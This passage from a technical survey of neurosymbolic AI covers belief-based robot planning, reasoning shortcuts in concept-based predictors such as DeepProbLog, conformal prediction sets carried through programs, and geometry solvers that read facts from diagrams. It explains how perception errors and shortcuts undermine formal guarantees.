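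Replanning does not reliably help here. RoVLaP drops a plan when new answers contradict its belief strongly enough, but when the vision-language model repeats an error, its new answers agree with that belief. Correcting the belief requires other evidence, such as a failed action or a view without the radio in it. RoVLaP could also give repeated views less weight, but engineers would need to measure how often the model repeats its mistakes.

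### What the belief planner's proofs assume

Azran and colleagues prove three results about RoVLaP. The first is that if the errors over all the predicates add up to less than the threshold, the set is certain to contain the true state, so the plan works from that state. A predicate's error is the distance between the belief and the truth, so a belief of 0.8 in something true has an error of 0.2.

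This condition is hard to meet in a large scene. With the 84 predicates of a hard blocks task and a threshold of 0.95, the average error must be below about 0.011, so the robot must be almost 99% sure of the right answer on average. If the condition fails, the set can still contain the true state, but the proof does not apply.

According to the second result, the belief becomes good enough after a finite number of observations. It needs two assumptions. In every observation, the model must give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, by at least a margin γ. Each predicate must also be visible in at least a fraction ρ of the observations. The number of observations then has to exceed

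T = (ln |F| − ln θ) / (ρ·C), where C = ln((1 + γ) / (1 − γ))

Here |F| is the number of predicates and θ is the threshold. Suppose the right answer always gets at least 60%, so γ is 0.2, and that every predicate is visible a quarter of the time. With 84 predicates and a threshold of 0.95, 45 observations are enough.

Azran and colleagues describe this as requiring a model that is only better than a random guess, but the assumption is stronger because it has to hold in every observation. If a model always gives the right answer at least 60% probability, a program that simply took the likelier answer would never misjudge a visible predicate. The proof therefore covers predicates that are sometimes out of view, but not cases like the book and the radio, where the model gives the wrong answer the higher probability. Assuming that the model favors the right answer on average might be enough for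 a similar proof, but only if the wrong answers do not persist from view to view.

The third result compares RoVLaP with a simpler planner that uses only the most likely state. If that state has a probability of 0.57 and the threshold is 0.95, RoVLaP's chance of taking an unsafe action is lower by at least 0.38. These probabilities come from the belief, so they match real risks only if the belief is calibrated. The proof also assumes that the simpler planner's plan is unsafe in every state except the most likely one. The plan may be safe in several others, such as states that differ only in which shelf holds a cup the robot never touches, so the real advantage can be smaller.

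### The cost of allowing for everything

A plan that works from every state gets harder to find as the set of possible states grows. If ten unseen predicates each have a probability of 0.5, they can combine into 1,024 equally likely states, and a plan must work from 973 of them to reach a threshold of 0.95. Constraints reduce the number of states, since a bowl can be in only one cabinet at a time, but a conformant plan would still have to search every cabinet that might hold the bowl. Sometimes no single sequence of actions works from every state in the set. RoVLaP then searches for the highest threshold at which a plan exists, so a user who asked for 95% may get a plan that covers much less.

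The questions also take time. RoVLaP asks one for each predicate after every action, and these calls usually take longer than the planning.

Temporal logic can express instructions that apply to a whole trip, such as "never carry the soup past the laptop," but the robot's map may give only a probable position for the laptop. If the robot accepts a 1% risk of passing too close at each of 20 points along its path, treating the points as independent gives a total risk of about 18%. But one wrong position on the map affects the whole path, so the risks overlap and the true total may be much closer to 1%. Assuming independence overstates the risk here, whereas with two views of the gripper it made the belief too confident. Planners that use beliefs need to know which errors tend to occur together, as well as how common they are.

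A robot can also act to find out what is true. Opening a cabinet shows whether the bowl is inside, and a plan that branches on what the robot sees would not have to allow for every possibility in advance. Azran and colleagues leave planning for the value of such actions to future work. The best action depends on why the robot is uncertain. For the book, another picture from the same spot would not help, so the robot has to move its arm until something other than the radio is behind the gripper.

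## Neurosymbolic predictors that are right for the wrong reasons

The household robots got their symbols from a general-purpose model that other people had trained. In a neurosymbolic predictor, engineers train the perception network themselves. The network outputs a probability for each concept, such as "this digit is a 3" or "there is a pedestrian ahead," and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer. Labeling every concept in every image is expensive, so engineers usually label only the answers and adjust the network until the rules produce the right ones. The network can therefore learn wrong concepts that happen to produce right answers.

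### How probability passes through the rules

The standard example comes from DeepProbLog, a programming language that *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced. The task is to add two handwritten digits, given only their images and, in training, their sum. The program needs one rule, which appears in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) in roughly this form:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2

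Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows N2, and Z = N1 + N2. A neural network supplies the facts about digits, and its ten outputs for an image serve as the probabilities that the image shows each digit from 0 to 9.

Say the network gives the first image a 70% chance of being a 3, 20% of being a 5 and 10% of being an 8. It gives the second image 60% for a 5, 30% for a 3 and 10% for a 6. Multiplying these gives the probability of each pair:

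| First image | Second is 5 (0.6) | Second is 3 (0.3) | Second is 6 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (0.7) | 0.42, sum 8 | 0.21, sum 6 | 0.07, sum 9 |
| 5 (0.2) | 0.12, sum 10 | 0.06, sum 8 | 0.02, sum 11 |
| 8 (0.1) | 0.06, sum 13 | 0.03, sum 11 | 0.01, sum 14 |

Two of the pairs add up to 8, so the probability of that answer is 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48. In general, the probability of an answer y for an input x is

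P(y | x) = Σ P(c₁ | x) · P(c₂ | x) · … · P(cₖ | x)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts c₁ to cₖ for which the rules give y. A system that committed to the likeliest digits would report 8 with no sign of doubt, while DeepProbLog reports it with a probability of 48%.

The logic adds no error, and it gives zero probability to any sum the digits cannot produce. But this guarantee is also conditional, because the 48% matches the real frequency only if the network's probabilities are calibrated and its errors on the two images are independent.

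### Learning digits from their sums

Training raises the probability of the correct answer. If the label is 8, the pair (3, 5) accounts for 0.42 of that answer's 0.48 probability, or 87.5%, and (5, 3) accounts for the rest. Training therefore makes the network more confident that the first image is a 3, although nobody has labeled that image. If the first image is actually a 5 and the second a 3, the update reinforces the wrong digits.

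Other sums can correct such mistakes if the training data are varied enough. MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of the task designed to lack that variety. Its digits appear only in the pairs 0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8, 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9. A network could read 0, 2 and 4 as one higher than they are, and 6 and 8 as one lower. It would then read 0+6 as 1+5, 2+8 as 3+7, 4+6 as 5+5, and 4+8 as 5+7, getting every sum right despite misreading every even digit. Given a 0 and a 2, it would answer 4 instead of 2.

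The shift can be any whole number from zero to five. The odd digits allow the same kind of shift, with 1 and 3 going up and 5, 7 and 9 going down. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 ways to read the digits that fit all the training sums, of which only one is correct.

Neurosymbolic predictors also get right answers for the wrong reasons in real training runs. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd using only the sums as labels. The model got 72% of the test sums right but identified both digits correctly only 13% of the time.

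### The pedestrian and the red light

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example with higher stakes. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and a network learns both concepts from dashcam images labeled only "stop" or "go." Because the rule treats the two concepts identically, the network can confuse them without increasing its training loss. In the paper's example, the "red light" concept responds to pedestrians as well as red lights. The problem is clearest in a network that swaps the two concepts.

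Now engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light but must still stop for people. The new rule is that in an emergency, the vehicle goes if there is no pedestrian:

| Scene | Swapped network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | **Go** | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | **Stop** | Go |
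| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |

With the swapped network, the car acts correctly in every scene under the ordinary rule, so no test of its actions under that rule would reveal the swap. Under the emergency rule, the car drives at the pedestrian and waits at a red light when no one is crossing.

Both rules are correct, and so is any proof about them. A verifier could prove that the emergency rule never returns "go" when the pedestrian concept is true. But Marconato and colleagues point out that such verification is untrustworthy when the concepts are wrong, because the proof is about a symbol that engineers named "pedestrian" and the network uses for something else.

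### What counts as a shortcut

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong way of reading the concepts that still leads to the right answers. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, give a formal definition. Let c be the true combination of concepts in an image, let β be the rules that turn concepts into an answer, and let α be a systematic misreading that replaces each combination with another. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination and

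β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every c that occurs in the training data. In the driving example, α turns "pedestrian only" into "red light only" and vice versa, and β returns "stop" for both.

Perfect rules do not help, because the definition already assumes that the rules β are perfect, and those rules make the two readings equivalent. More data of the same kind does not help either. Training compares the network's answers with the labels, and a network that has learned α gives the same answers as one that has learned the true concepts, so both reach the lowest possible loss however many images they are trained on.

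Adding a different kind of data can resolve the ambiguity. If MNIST-EvenOdd also included 0+0 = 0, the network would have to read 0 correctly. The pair 0+6 would then determine 6, 4+6 would determine 4, and so on through the even digits. Emergency scenes with pedestrians would likewise resolve the ambiguity for the car. But someone has to know which cases are missing, and the car's perfect record on ordinary roads doesn't reveal them.

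Marconato and colleagues name the loss function and the set of functions the network can learn as factors, in addition to the rules and the coverage of the data. For instance, a network that examines both digit images together could swap the two digits in its output, which leaves every sum unchanged, while a network that reads one image at a time cannot.

### Why independent concepts cannot express doubt

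If the data do not distinguish the correct reading from a shortcut, the network should ideally be unsure between them. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the most common design usually makes such uncertainty impossible.

That design has one classifier for each concept and multiplies their probabilities, as in the digit table above. With this independence assumption, finding the probability of an answer takes much less computation, but the network cannot represent a link between concepts, such as "one of these is true, but it is unclear which."

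Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate the problem with two images that each show a 0 or a 1. The answer is "yes" if the digits differ and "no" if they match. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets every answer right. When they trained a network with independent concepts 20 times, all 20 runs learned to answer correctly, 11 of them with the digits swapped.

For a pair that differs, an honest network would give 50% to (0, 1) and 50% to (1, 0). Let p be its probability that the first digit is a 1, and q its probability that the second is. With independent concepts, the probability that the digits match is

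p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

To give "yes" a probability of 100%, the network has to make this sum zero. Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero, which happens only if p is 1 and q is 0, or the reverse. Full confidence in the answer therefore requires full confidence in each digit. If the network sets p and q to 0.5, each of the four combinations gets 25%, and "yes" gets 50%.

The general theorem concerns the set of concept combinations that the possible shortcuts could substitute for the true one. A network that treats concepts as independent can spread its probability over the whole set and still be sure of the answer only if some concepts have fixed values and the others take every possible combination of values. This holds when the answer depends on the first concept and ignores the second, since doubt about the second then doesn't affect the answer. Van Krieken and colleagues consider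 such tasks meaningless in practice. The network can represent every degree of doubt only if the set contains at most two combinations, differing in a single concept.

The same argument applies to the car. Suppose a scene has a pedestrian and no red light, and the network cannot tell the two concepts apart. If it treats them as independent and gives each 50%, it assigns 25% to "neither," so the ordinary rule returns "go" with a probability of 25%. Training penalizes this and pushes the network to commit to one reading. A network that could assign 50% to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only" would always stop under the ordinary rule. Under the emergency rule, it would give "go" a probability of only 50%, and a car designed to be cautious could stop in that case.

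Van Krieken and colleagues also note that the independence assumption fails even without shortcuts when the image doesn't show everything. If a truck blocks part of the road, the true values of two hidden concepts may be linked, and separate probabilities for each concept cannot represent that.

### The case for independence

Van Krieken et al. (2024) argued that the independence assumption pushes networks toward arbitrary certainty. Their example was a traffic light with a red and a green lamp, at most one of which may be on. In response, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) dispute that independence is the cause in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*.

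Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires represented each lamp with an image of a digit, where 1 means "on." When they trained only on legal scenes, the network learned that both lamps are always off, which satisfies the rule. They attribute this to the absence of scenes that break the rule, which the usual loss function includes. When the training data also included scenes with both lamps on, the network that treated the lamps as independent identified all four combinations almost perfectly. A single network that assigned probabilities directly to the four combinations did worse and gave all the legal scenes the same label.

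They also argue that independence does not limit what DeepProbLog can express, because a program can build linked facts out of independent ones, just as one hidden coin flip can determine two visible outcomes.

Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the traffic light with counterexamples has no shortcuts. "Both lamps on" is the only way to break the rule, so those scenes teach the network what a 1 looks like, and it can work out the 0 from the others. The task with matching and differing digits contains no such scene. They compared several designs on both tasks. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the network's confidence and its accuracy on the concepts:

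| Network and loss function | Traffic light: concepts correct | Traffic light: calibration error | Differing digits: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent concepts, usual loss | 99.9% | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Second concept depends on first, usual loss | 99.9% | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| Second concept depends on first, loss that rewards doubt | 88.8% | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| One probability per combination, loss that rewards doubt | 75.7% | 0.8 | 6.6 |

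The second row shows that the more flexible network, which drops the independence assumption, was just as overconfident with the usual loss. The loss that spreads probability over every combination consistent with the answer reduced the overconfidence, but it made the concepts less accurate on the traffic light, where the data did determine them. To choose between the two losses, an engineer would need to know in advance whether a task has shortcuts.

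On expressiveness, van Krieken and colleagues accept that a programmer can add hidden facts to a DeepProbLog program, but note that the shared benchmarks use fixed programs without them. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) similarly treats independence as a modeling choice and limits the negative results to predictors that assume it. Bortolotti and colleagues say this assumption is common practice. The two camps' experiments are therefore compatible, and the camps disagree mostly about which tasks are typical. Driving looks more like the differing digits, since many combinations of concepts lead to "stop."

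### Labels and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared this with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, using DeepProbLog and two other ways of training through rules. Semantic loss penalizes concepts that break the rules, and logic tensor networks use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. The scores are F1 scores for the digits, which combine how many of each digit the network finds with how often it is right, and 1 is perfect:

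| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Encouraging varied predictions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Both of these | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Prototypes, one labeled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In MNIST-EvenOdd, how a network reads 4 determines how it reads every other even digit, and how it reads 9 does the same for the odd digits. Labels for 4 and 9 therefore rule out all 35 shortcuts in theory, but the networks in the second row still learned the wrong digits. Removing the shortcuts makes the correct reading the only perfect solution, but training can still settle on an imperfect one.

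Prototypes give the labels more influence. The network maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and the prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labeled images. The probability of a concept falls with the squared distance to its prototype. If an image has squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from three prototypes, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Each training update depends on these distances as well as the rules, so an image that resembles the labeled 4 tends to stay classified as a 4 even when the rules would accept a 5.

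In Kand-Logic, a task with colored shapes, one labeled image per concept raised DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94. Most of that gain came from the labels, since a standard network pretrained on the same images and altered copies of them reached 0.91. The prototypes mattered much more on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the prototype method scored 0.96 and the pretrained network scored 0.55. The method also needs labeled images for nearly every concept. When one Kand-Logic concept had none, the score fell to 0.65, and when two had none, it fell to 0.42.

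Real driving images were much harder. After Andolfi and Giunchiglia labeled 126 images from BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam scenes with 21 concepts, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.16. The spread between runs was about 0.15, so the improvement could be chance, and 0.16 is still far too low to rely on. Their theory assumes that images of one concept gather around one point, which is plausible for handwritten digits but probably much less so for pedestrians, who can be near or far, partly hidden, or in the dark.

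### Finding the shortcuts before training

Engineers can check the rules for reasoning shortcuts before training a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that searches for every way to assign meanings to the network's outputs that satisfies all the training constraints. If only the intended assignment does, no shortcut exists.

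In their smallest example, four outputs n₀ to n₃ stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once, and the training data establish only that n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. The output n₀ can be any of the four digits, which determines n₃, and n₁ can then be either of the two left over, which determines n₂. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 assignments, seven of them shortcuts. The program removes the shortcuts by pinning one concept at a time to its correct meaning. Pinning n₁ to 1 leaves two assignments, and then pinning n₀ to 0 leaves only the correct one.

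Takemura and colleagues ran the program on eight benchmarks, stopping the count at 10,000. These are the results for five of them, without the requirement that each meaning be used only once:

| Benchmark | Concepts | Shortcuts | Concepts pinned to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching or differing digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (colored shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 8 |
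| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | Repair failed |

For the digits, the rules constrain the concepts enough that pinning one or two is sufficient. For BDD-OIA, the rules alone identified none of the 21 concepts, and the program had to pin all of them, which amounts to labeling everything. The true results may be better, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples for each of the non-digit benchmarks, and real training data could rule out many of the shortcuts. The failure on SDD-OIA is odd, since pinning all 21 concepts leaves a single assignment by definition. Takemura and colleagues attribute it to weak constraints, but the repair procedure may be at fault.

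Each search took about half a second or less, but the problem is coNP-complete in general, so some sets of rules could take impractically long. The larger limitation is that the analysis covers the rules but not training. To pin a concept in practice, engineers have to collect labeled images and hope the network learns from them, and the labels for 4 and 9 show that it may not.

### Carrying prediction sets through a program

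When engineers cannot be sure of the concepts, they can still report which answers are plausible. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) replaces each network output with a conformal prediction set and runs the rest of the program on the sets. Running the program on sets is an idea borrowed from abstract interpretation, which analyzes programs by following descriptions of many values at once.

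If the set for one image is {3, 5} and the set for another is {5, 6}, the possible sums are 8, 9, 10 and 11. Suppose each set misses the true digit at most 2.5% of the time. Adding these probabilities shows that the chance of either set missing is at most 5%, so the set of sums contains the true sum with a probability of at least 95%. This holds whether or not the errors are independent.

Their main example is a program that counts the people within 300 pixels of the left edge of a photograph. Two people are in that area, but the detector misses one, so the ordinary program returns 1. In the new version, each detection has a set of possible categories and a range of possible positions. An object that is certainly a person and certainly close enough adds one to both ends of the range, and an object that only might meet both conditions adds one to the upper end. For this photograph, the program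 returns a range of 1 to 3.

The ranges grow as programs get longer. If a program adds ten digits and each could be any of three neighboring values, the sum could be any of 21 values. Each digit's set must also be more reliable to keep the overall guarantee, so the sets get larger. Ramalingam and colleagues narrow the ranges by also calibrating intermediate results. In the photograph, calibrating the count directly gives 0 to 2, and the overlap with 1 to 3 is 1 to 2. However, engineers must then know the whole program in advance, so they lose some of the freedom to calibrate each part once and combine the parts as they like.

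### What the sets leave uncovered

A set of answers can be reliable even when the concepts behind it are wrong. If engineers calibrate only the car's actions under the ordinary rule, the swapped network makes no errors and the set always contains only the correct action. The guarantee holds under that rule but does not carry over to the emergency rule.

Calibrating the concepts themselves would expose the swap. In scenes with only a pedestrian, the network gives almost no probability to "pedestrian." If such scenes make up a sizable share of the calibration data, the cutoff has to be loose enough to include the true value despite its low probability, so the set for each concept contains both "yes" and "no." The emergency rule then returns both "go" and "stop," which allows the car to stop. But this calibration requires images with labeled concepts, and engineers who have those could also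 find the shortcut by checking the network's accuracy on the concepts.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd with only the sums as labels. When they applied the method of Ramalingam and colleagues, the concept set contained all 100 possible pairs of digits, but only 12% of those pairs had a sum in the method's set of sums. The method removes sums that no remaining pair adds up to, but it does not remove pairs whose sums it has ruled out.

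Their own method, COCOCO, removes both, and one pass is enough to make the two sets consistent. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it cut the average concept set from 100 pairs to about 12 and still contained the true pair 90% of the time. But those 12 are all the pairs that add up to one of the remaining sums (nine pairs add up to 10, for example). The rules narrowed the set, and the network contributed no information about which digits were in the images.

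Removing inconsistent pairs also makes the sets somewhat less reliable. If the concept set and the answer set each have a 90% guarantee, the guarantee falls to 80% after the removal, because an error in either set can now remove the truth from both. On chest X-rays, when training included concept labels, the average concept set shrank from 5.3 combinations to 2.9, but the share of sets containing the true combination fell from 91% to 83%.

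All of this assumes the rules are correct and complete. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' image benchmarks, the concepts cannot distinguish a dog from a horse or a car from a truck, so even perfect perception would not determine the answer. The guarantee for the answer falls from 80% to 62% in that benchmark, although the observed figure was 89%. The calibration images must also resemble those the system will process, and a set of ordinary commutes may contain very few scenes like those an ambulance drives through.

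## Geometry solvers that read diagrams

A school geometry problem is often a drawing with a few words, such as "Find x." Nearly all the premises are in the drawing, so a program that uses theorems to derive the answer must first read the premises from the image. To measure how much accuracy is lost to perception errors, people can write down the correct facts for each drawing, give them to the same prover, and compare its accuracy in the two runs.

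### From a drawing to an answer

Lu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-GPS*, described an early solver of this kind and a set of 3,002 textbook problems, Geometry3K, for testing it. Fewer than 1% of the problems have a solution without the drawing. Inter-GPS works in four stages:

1. A program matches the text against templates and turns it into formal facts and a goal, such as Find(PerimeterOf(Parallelogram(J,K,L,M))).
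2. An image-processing method finds points, lines and circles in the drawing. A neural network locates symbols and labels, and text-recognition software reads the labels.
3. The program attaches each symbol to nearby elements that it could apply to. For example, it can attach a parallel mark only to two lines with the same slope.
4. A symbolic engine applies 17 theorems to the combined facts. Each theorem adds its conclusion to the list whenever its premises are there, until the engine has enough equations to solve for the answer.

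The theorems are true, so the answer is correct if the facts are.

### What perception costs

Lu and colleagues' annotators wrote out the correct facts for every problem, which allowed the team to replace the machine's reading of the text, the drawing or both. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions that Inter-GPS got right:

| | Machine reads the drawing | People annotate the drawing |
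|---|---|---|
| Machine reads the text | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| People annotate the text | 58.0% | 78.3% |

Perception costs about 21 percentage points in total, and nearly all of that comes from the drawing.

Perception errors reduce the share of problems Inter-GPS solves by more than the drop in its score, because it picks one of the four options at random when it finds no answer. If it solves a share p of the problems and guesses on the rest, its score is p + (1 − p)/4. A score of 57.5% then means that it solved about 43%, and 78.3% means about 71%, so perception errors reduce the share solved by about 28 percentage points.

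AutoGPS, a newer solver, has a much stronger engine. Ping, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *AutoGPS*, tested it on Geometry3K without giving it answer options. It solved 94.5% of the test problems from annotated facts and 75.4% from facts that it read with the help of GPT-4o. The gap is 19 points, even though they counted a machine-read problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Perception accounts for about half of Inter-GPS's failures, after correcting for guesses, and more than three quarters of AutoGPS's.

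Even the 75.4% may be an overestimate. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of AutoGPS that solved only 65.6% when text-recognition software also had to read the printed labels. Labels in geometry drawings are small, slanted and often crossed by other marks. In one of the paper's examples, the software read the length x+1 as x1.

The most accurate of these solvers, BiNSGPS, solved 90.5% of the problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that its diagram network identifies points, lines and circles with over 99% accuracy, but only 80 of the 100 whole problems they checked had a completely correct set of facts. A Geometry3K drawing has about nine facts on average, so if each fact had an independent 1% chance of error, about 91% of drawings would have no mistakes. The remaining errors probably come from harder judgments, such as which shape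 the text refers to.

General-purpose models also have trouble with drawings. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.2 solved 77.9% of the problems directly. *Geoparsing* (2026) gives three examples in which adding a machine-generated formal description of the drawing corrected GPT-5.2's reasoning.

### One problem and three misreadings

Triangle ABC has a right-angle mark at C and a 35° label at A. Point D lies on side AB and point E on side BC. Angle BED is labeled 80°, and the problem asks for angle BDE.

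With the correct facts, the engine needs two steps. The angles of ABC add up to 180°, so angle B is 55°. Triangle BDE has the same angle at B, so angle BDE is 180° − 55° − 80° = 45°.

If the network misses the right-angle mark, angle B could be anything between 0° and 100°, and so could the answer. The engine applies every theorem it has and stops when it can derive nothing new.

Next, suppose the network finds the mark but reports that DE is parallel to AC. The two lines are only 10° from parallel, so this is an easy mistake in a small drawing. Parallel lines make equal corresponding angles, so the engine concludes in one step that angle BDE equals angle A, which is 35°. The step is valid, and the proof is shorter than the correct one.

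Finally, suppose the network reads everything correctly except the label 80°, which it reads as 60°. The engine follows the same steps as in the correct proof and gets 65°.

| Misreading | Answer | Do the facts contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45° | No |
| Right-angle mark missed | None | No |
| DE read as parallel to AC | 35° | Yes |
| 80° read as 60° | 65° | No |

Missing the right-angle mark causes a visible failure, because a sound engine with too few facts returns nothing and a person can look at the drawing again. The other two misreadings cause silent failures, because the engine returns a number and a valid proof, and nothing in the proof shows that a premise is false.

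Most of the time, AutoGPS seems to fail visibly, by returning no answer instead of a wrong one. Ping and colleagues found that more than 90% of the answers it returned were correct. If that rate applies to the run in which it solved 75.4% of the problems, it returned a wrong answer for at most about 8% of them and no answer for at least 16%.

A solver can also hide a failure by giving an answer it did not derive. Inter-GPS guesses among the options. If BiNSGPS has not solved a problem after several rounds, it uses its language model to answer directly. This happened on 105 questions across two test sets, and only a third of those answers were right.

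Misreadings can also go unnoticed when the answer is right. Human experts checked AutoGPS's reasoning on 100 problems that it had solved and found an error in one. A label of 13 was between two segments, and the solver attached it to the wrong one. The facts were still consistent and the answer was correct, so neither a consistency check nor an answer key would have caught the error.

### What follows from a contradiction

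With the false parallel, the corresponding angles give 35°, while the original proof still gives 45°. If both are true, then 35 = 45, so 0 = 10, and dividing by 10 gives 0 = 1. Any answer now has a proof, which logicians call the principle of explosion. For example, 70 = 45 + 25 × 1, and replacing the 1 with 0 gives 70 = 45, so the angle is also 70°.

Geometry engines apply a limited list of theorems, and many stop at the first answer, so they usually don't derive every consequence of their input. The answer may then depend on which theorem the engine tries first. An engine that kept going could detect that it had derived two different values for the same angle.

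A check for contradictions can reveal a perception error whenever the network adds a false fact to a complete and correct list. If the correct facts determine the answer and the false one leads to a different answer, the list must be contradictory. When a false fact replaces a true one, as when the network reads an 80° angle as 60°, the list can be consistent, and then no check on the facts alone will find the error.

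### Comparing the text with the drawing

*Pi-GPS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the drawing to complete the text. A problem may mention "the rectangle" without naming its corners, so the text program leaves a blank. A vision-language model fills in the blank from the drawing. Exact rules then check that the points it names exist in the drawing, form a closed shape in the right order, and have coordinates that fit the kind of shape.

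Without this module, Pi-GPS solved 63.2% of the Geometry3K problems. Adding the vision-language model with general instructions lowered the figure to 62.4%, and instructions tailored to each kind of blank raised it to 64.2%. Adding the exact checks raised it to 70.6%, so most of the improvement came from the checks. However, the checks take their points and lines from the diagram network, so they inherit its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues note that the network often misreads tangency.

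Text can also correct the drawing. *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction* (2026) filters the facts read from the drawing against the problem text, because textbook drawings are often rough and can mislead. This only helps with facts the text mentions. Li and colleagues' solver, SD-GPS, uses one model to read the text and drawing together. Before the team added its last component, it solved 94.3% of the problems whose text named every point in the drawing, but only 77.7% of those where the text and drawing were hardest to match. In the worked problem, if the text only asks for angle BDE, nothing in it contradicts the parallel.

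### Redrawing the figure from the facts

A program can test a list of facts by trying to draw a figure that satisfies all of them. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe such a method. For each exact fact c, they define a function f_c of the points' coordinates x that equals zero when the fact holds. The program starts from several rough arrangements and moves the points to reduce

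Σ f_c(x)²

plus penalties for points that coincide or lie on the wrong side of a line. A more precise numerical method then finishes the job. The program found figures for 43 of 44 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

AlphaGeometry 2 uses the method because its engine needs a figure, but the method would also expose contradictions. In the worked problem, if DE is parallel to AC, angle BED must equal the right angle at C, so it cannot be 80° in any figure. A failed search suggests a contradiction but does not prove one, because the program may have missed a valid figure.

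The misread 60° label would pass this test, because a figure with that angle exists. Engineers could notice the wrong angle by comparing the new figure with the original, but only if the original was drawn to scale.

### Rejecting contradictory facts

AutoGPS checks its list of facts for contradictions before it starts reasoning. If the list has A, B and C on one line but also includes a triangle ABC, AutoGPS sends the vision-language model an error message and asks for a corrected list. If the list is still inconsistent after a fixed number of attempts, AutoGPS marks the problem as unsolvable. In one comparison, 71.2% of the problems were solved with up to five rounds of correction, and 66.3% with a majority vote over five separate readings.

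The check also adds facts that follow from the others. Without it, AutoGPS solved only about 55% of the problems, even when given annotated facts. Since the annotated facts should contain few contradictions, much of the benefit probably comes from adding these missing facts.

Checking once at the start can miss contradictions that emerge only during the proof. The false parallel is an example, since each fact looks plausible until the engine compares the angles. AutoGPS detected a conflict while reasoning when a side of a right triangle came out longer than the hypotenuse, but Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot correct the facts at that stage. BiNSGPS stops when it finds a conflict and sends it to a vision-language model, which can change or delete facts before the engine tries again.

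In one example, the solver had to find the area of a rhombus, but its list of facts named B as a corner when B was the point where the diagonals cross. The engine reported an error, the model looked at the drawing again and renamed the corners, and the engine found the correct area.

A contradiction doesn't show which of the conflicting facts is wrong. In the worked problem, the solver could remove the parallel condition and get 45°, or remove the right angle and the 80° label and get 35°. BiNSGPS narrows the choice by treating the points, lines and positions from its diagram network as correct. The rest of the choice relies on the vision-language model's judgment, so the repair isn't guaranteed to be correct.

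When its engine gets stuck without a contradiction, BiNSGPS takes a further risk by letting the model propose new facts, which the engine uses unless they cause a conflict. A false proposal that fits the other facts would become a premise. SD-GPS accepts a proposed step only if its engine can verify it from the facts it already has. Correcting contradictions alone raised BiNSGPS's accuracy from 73.3% to 80.4%, and allowing new facts as well raised it to 90.5%, so the looser rule accounts for some of its lead.

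Li and colleagues also use the engine to train the network. After learning from annotated examples, the network gets a reward when its facts are well formed and consistent and lead to the right answer. This raised accuracy from 74.9% to 79.5%. But rewarding right answers could encourage reasoning shortcuts, as it does in neurosymbolic predictors.

### What AlphaGeometry takes as input

The best-known geometry provers avoid most of these problems because they don't start from a picture. Olympiad problems usually describe the whole configuration in words, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) needed a person to translate those words into its formal language. For example, the person would enter a triangle, the condition AB = AC, and the goal of proving two angles equal.

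AlphaGeometry 2 partly automates the translation of problems into its formal language. Chervonyi and colleagues translated several dozen problems by hand and gave them as examples to Gemini, Google's language model. For each new problem, Gemini produces five translations and combines them into one. Gemini translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 that the formal language can express.

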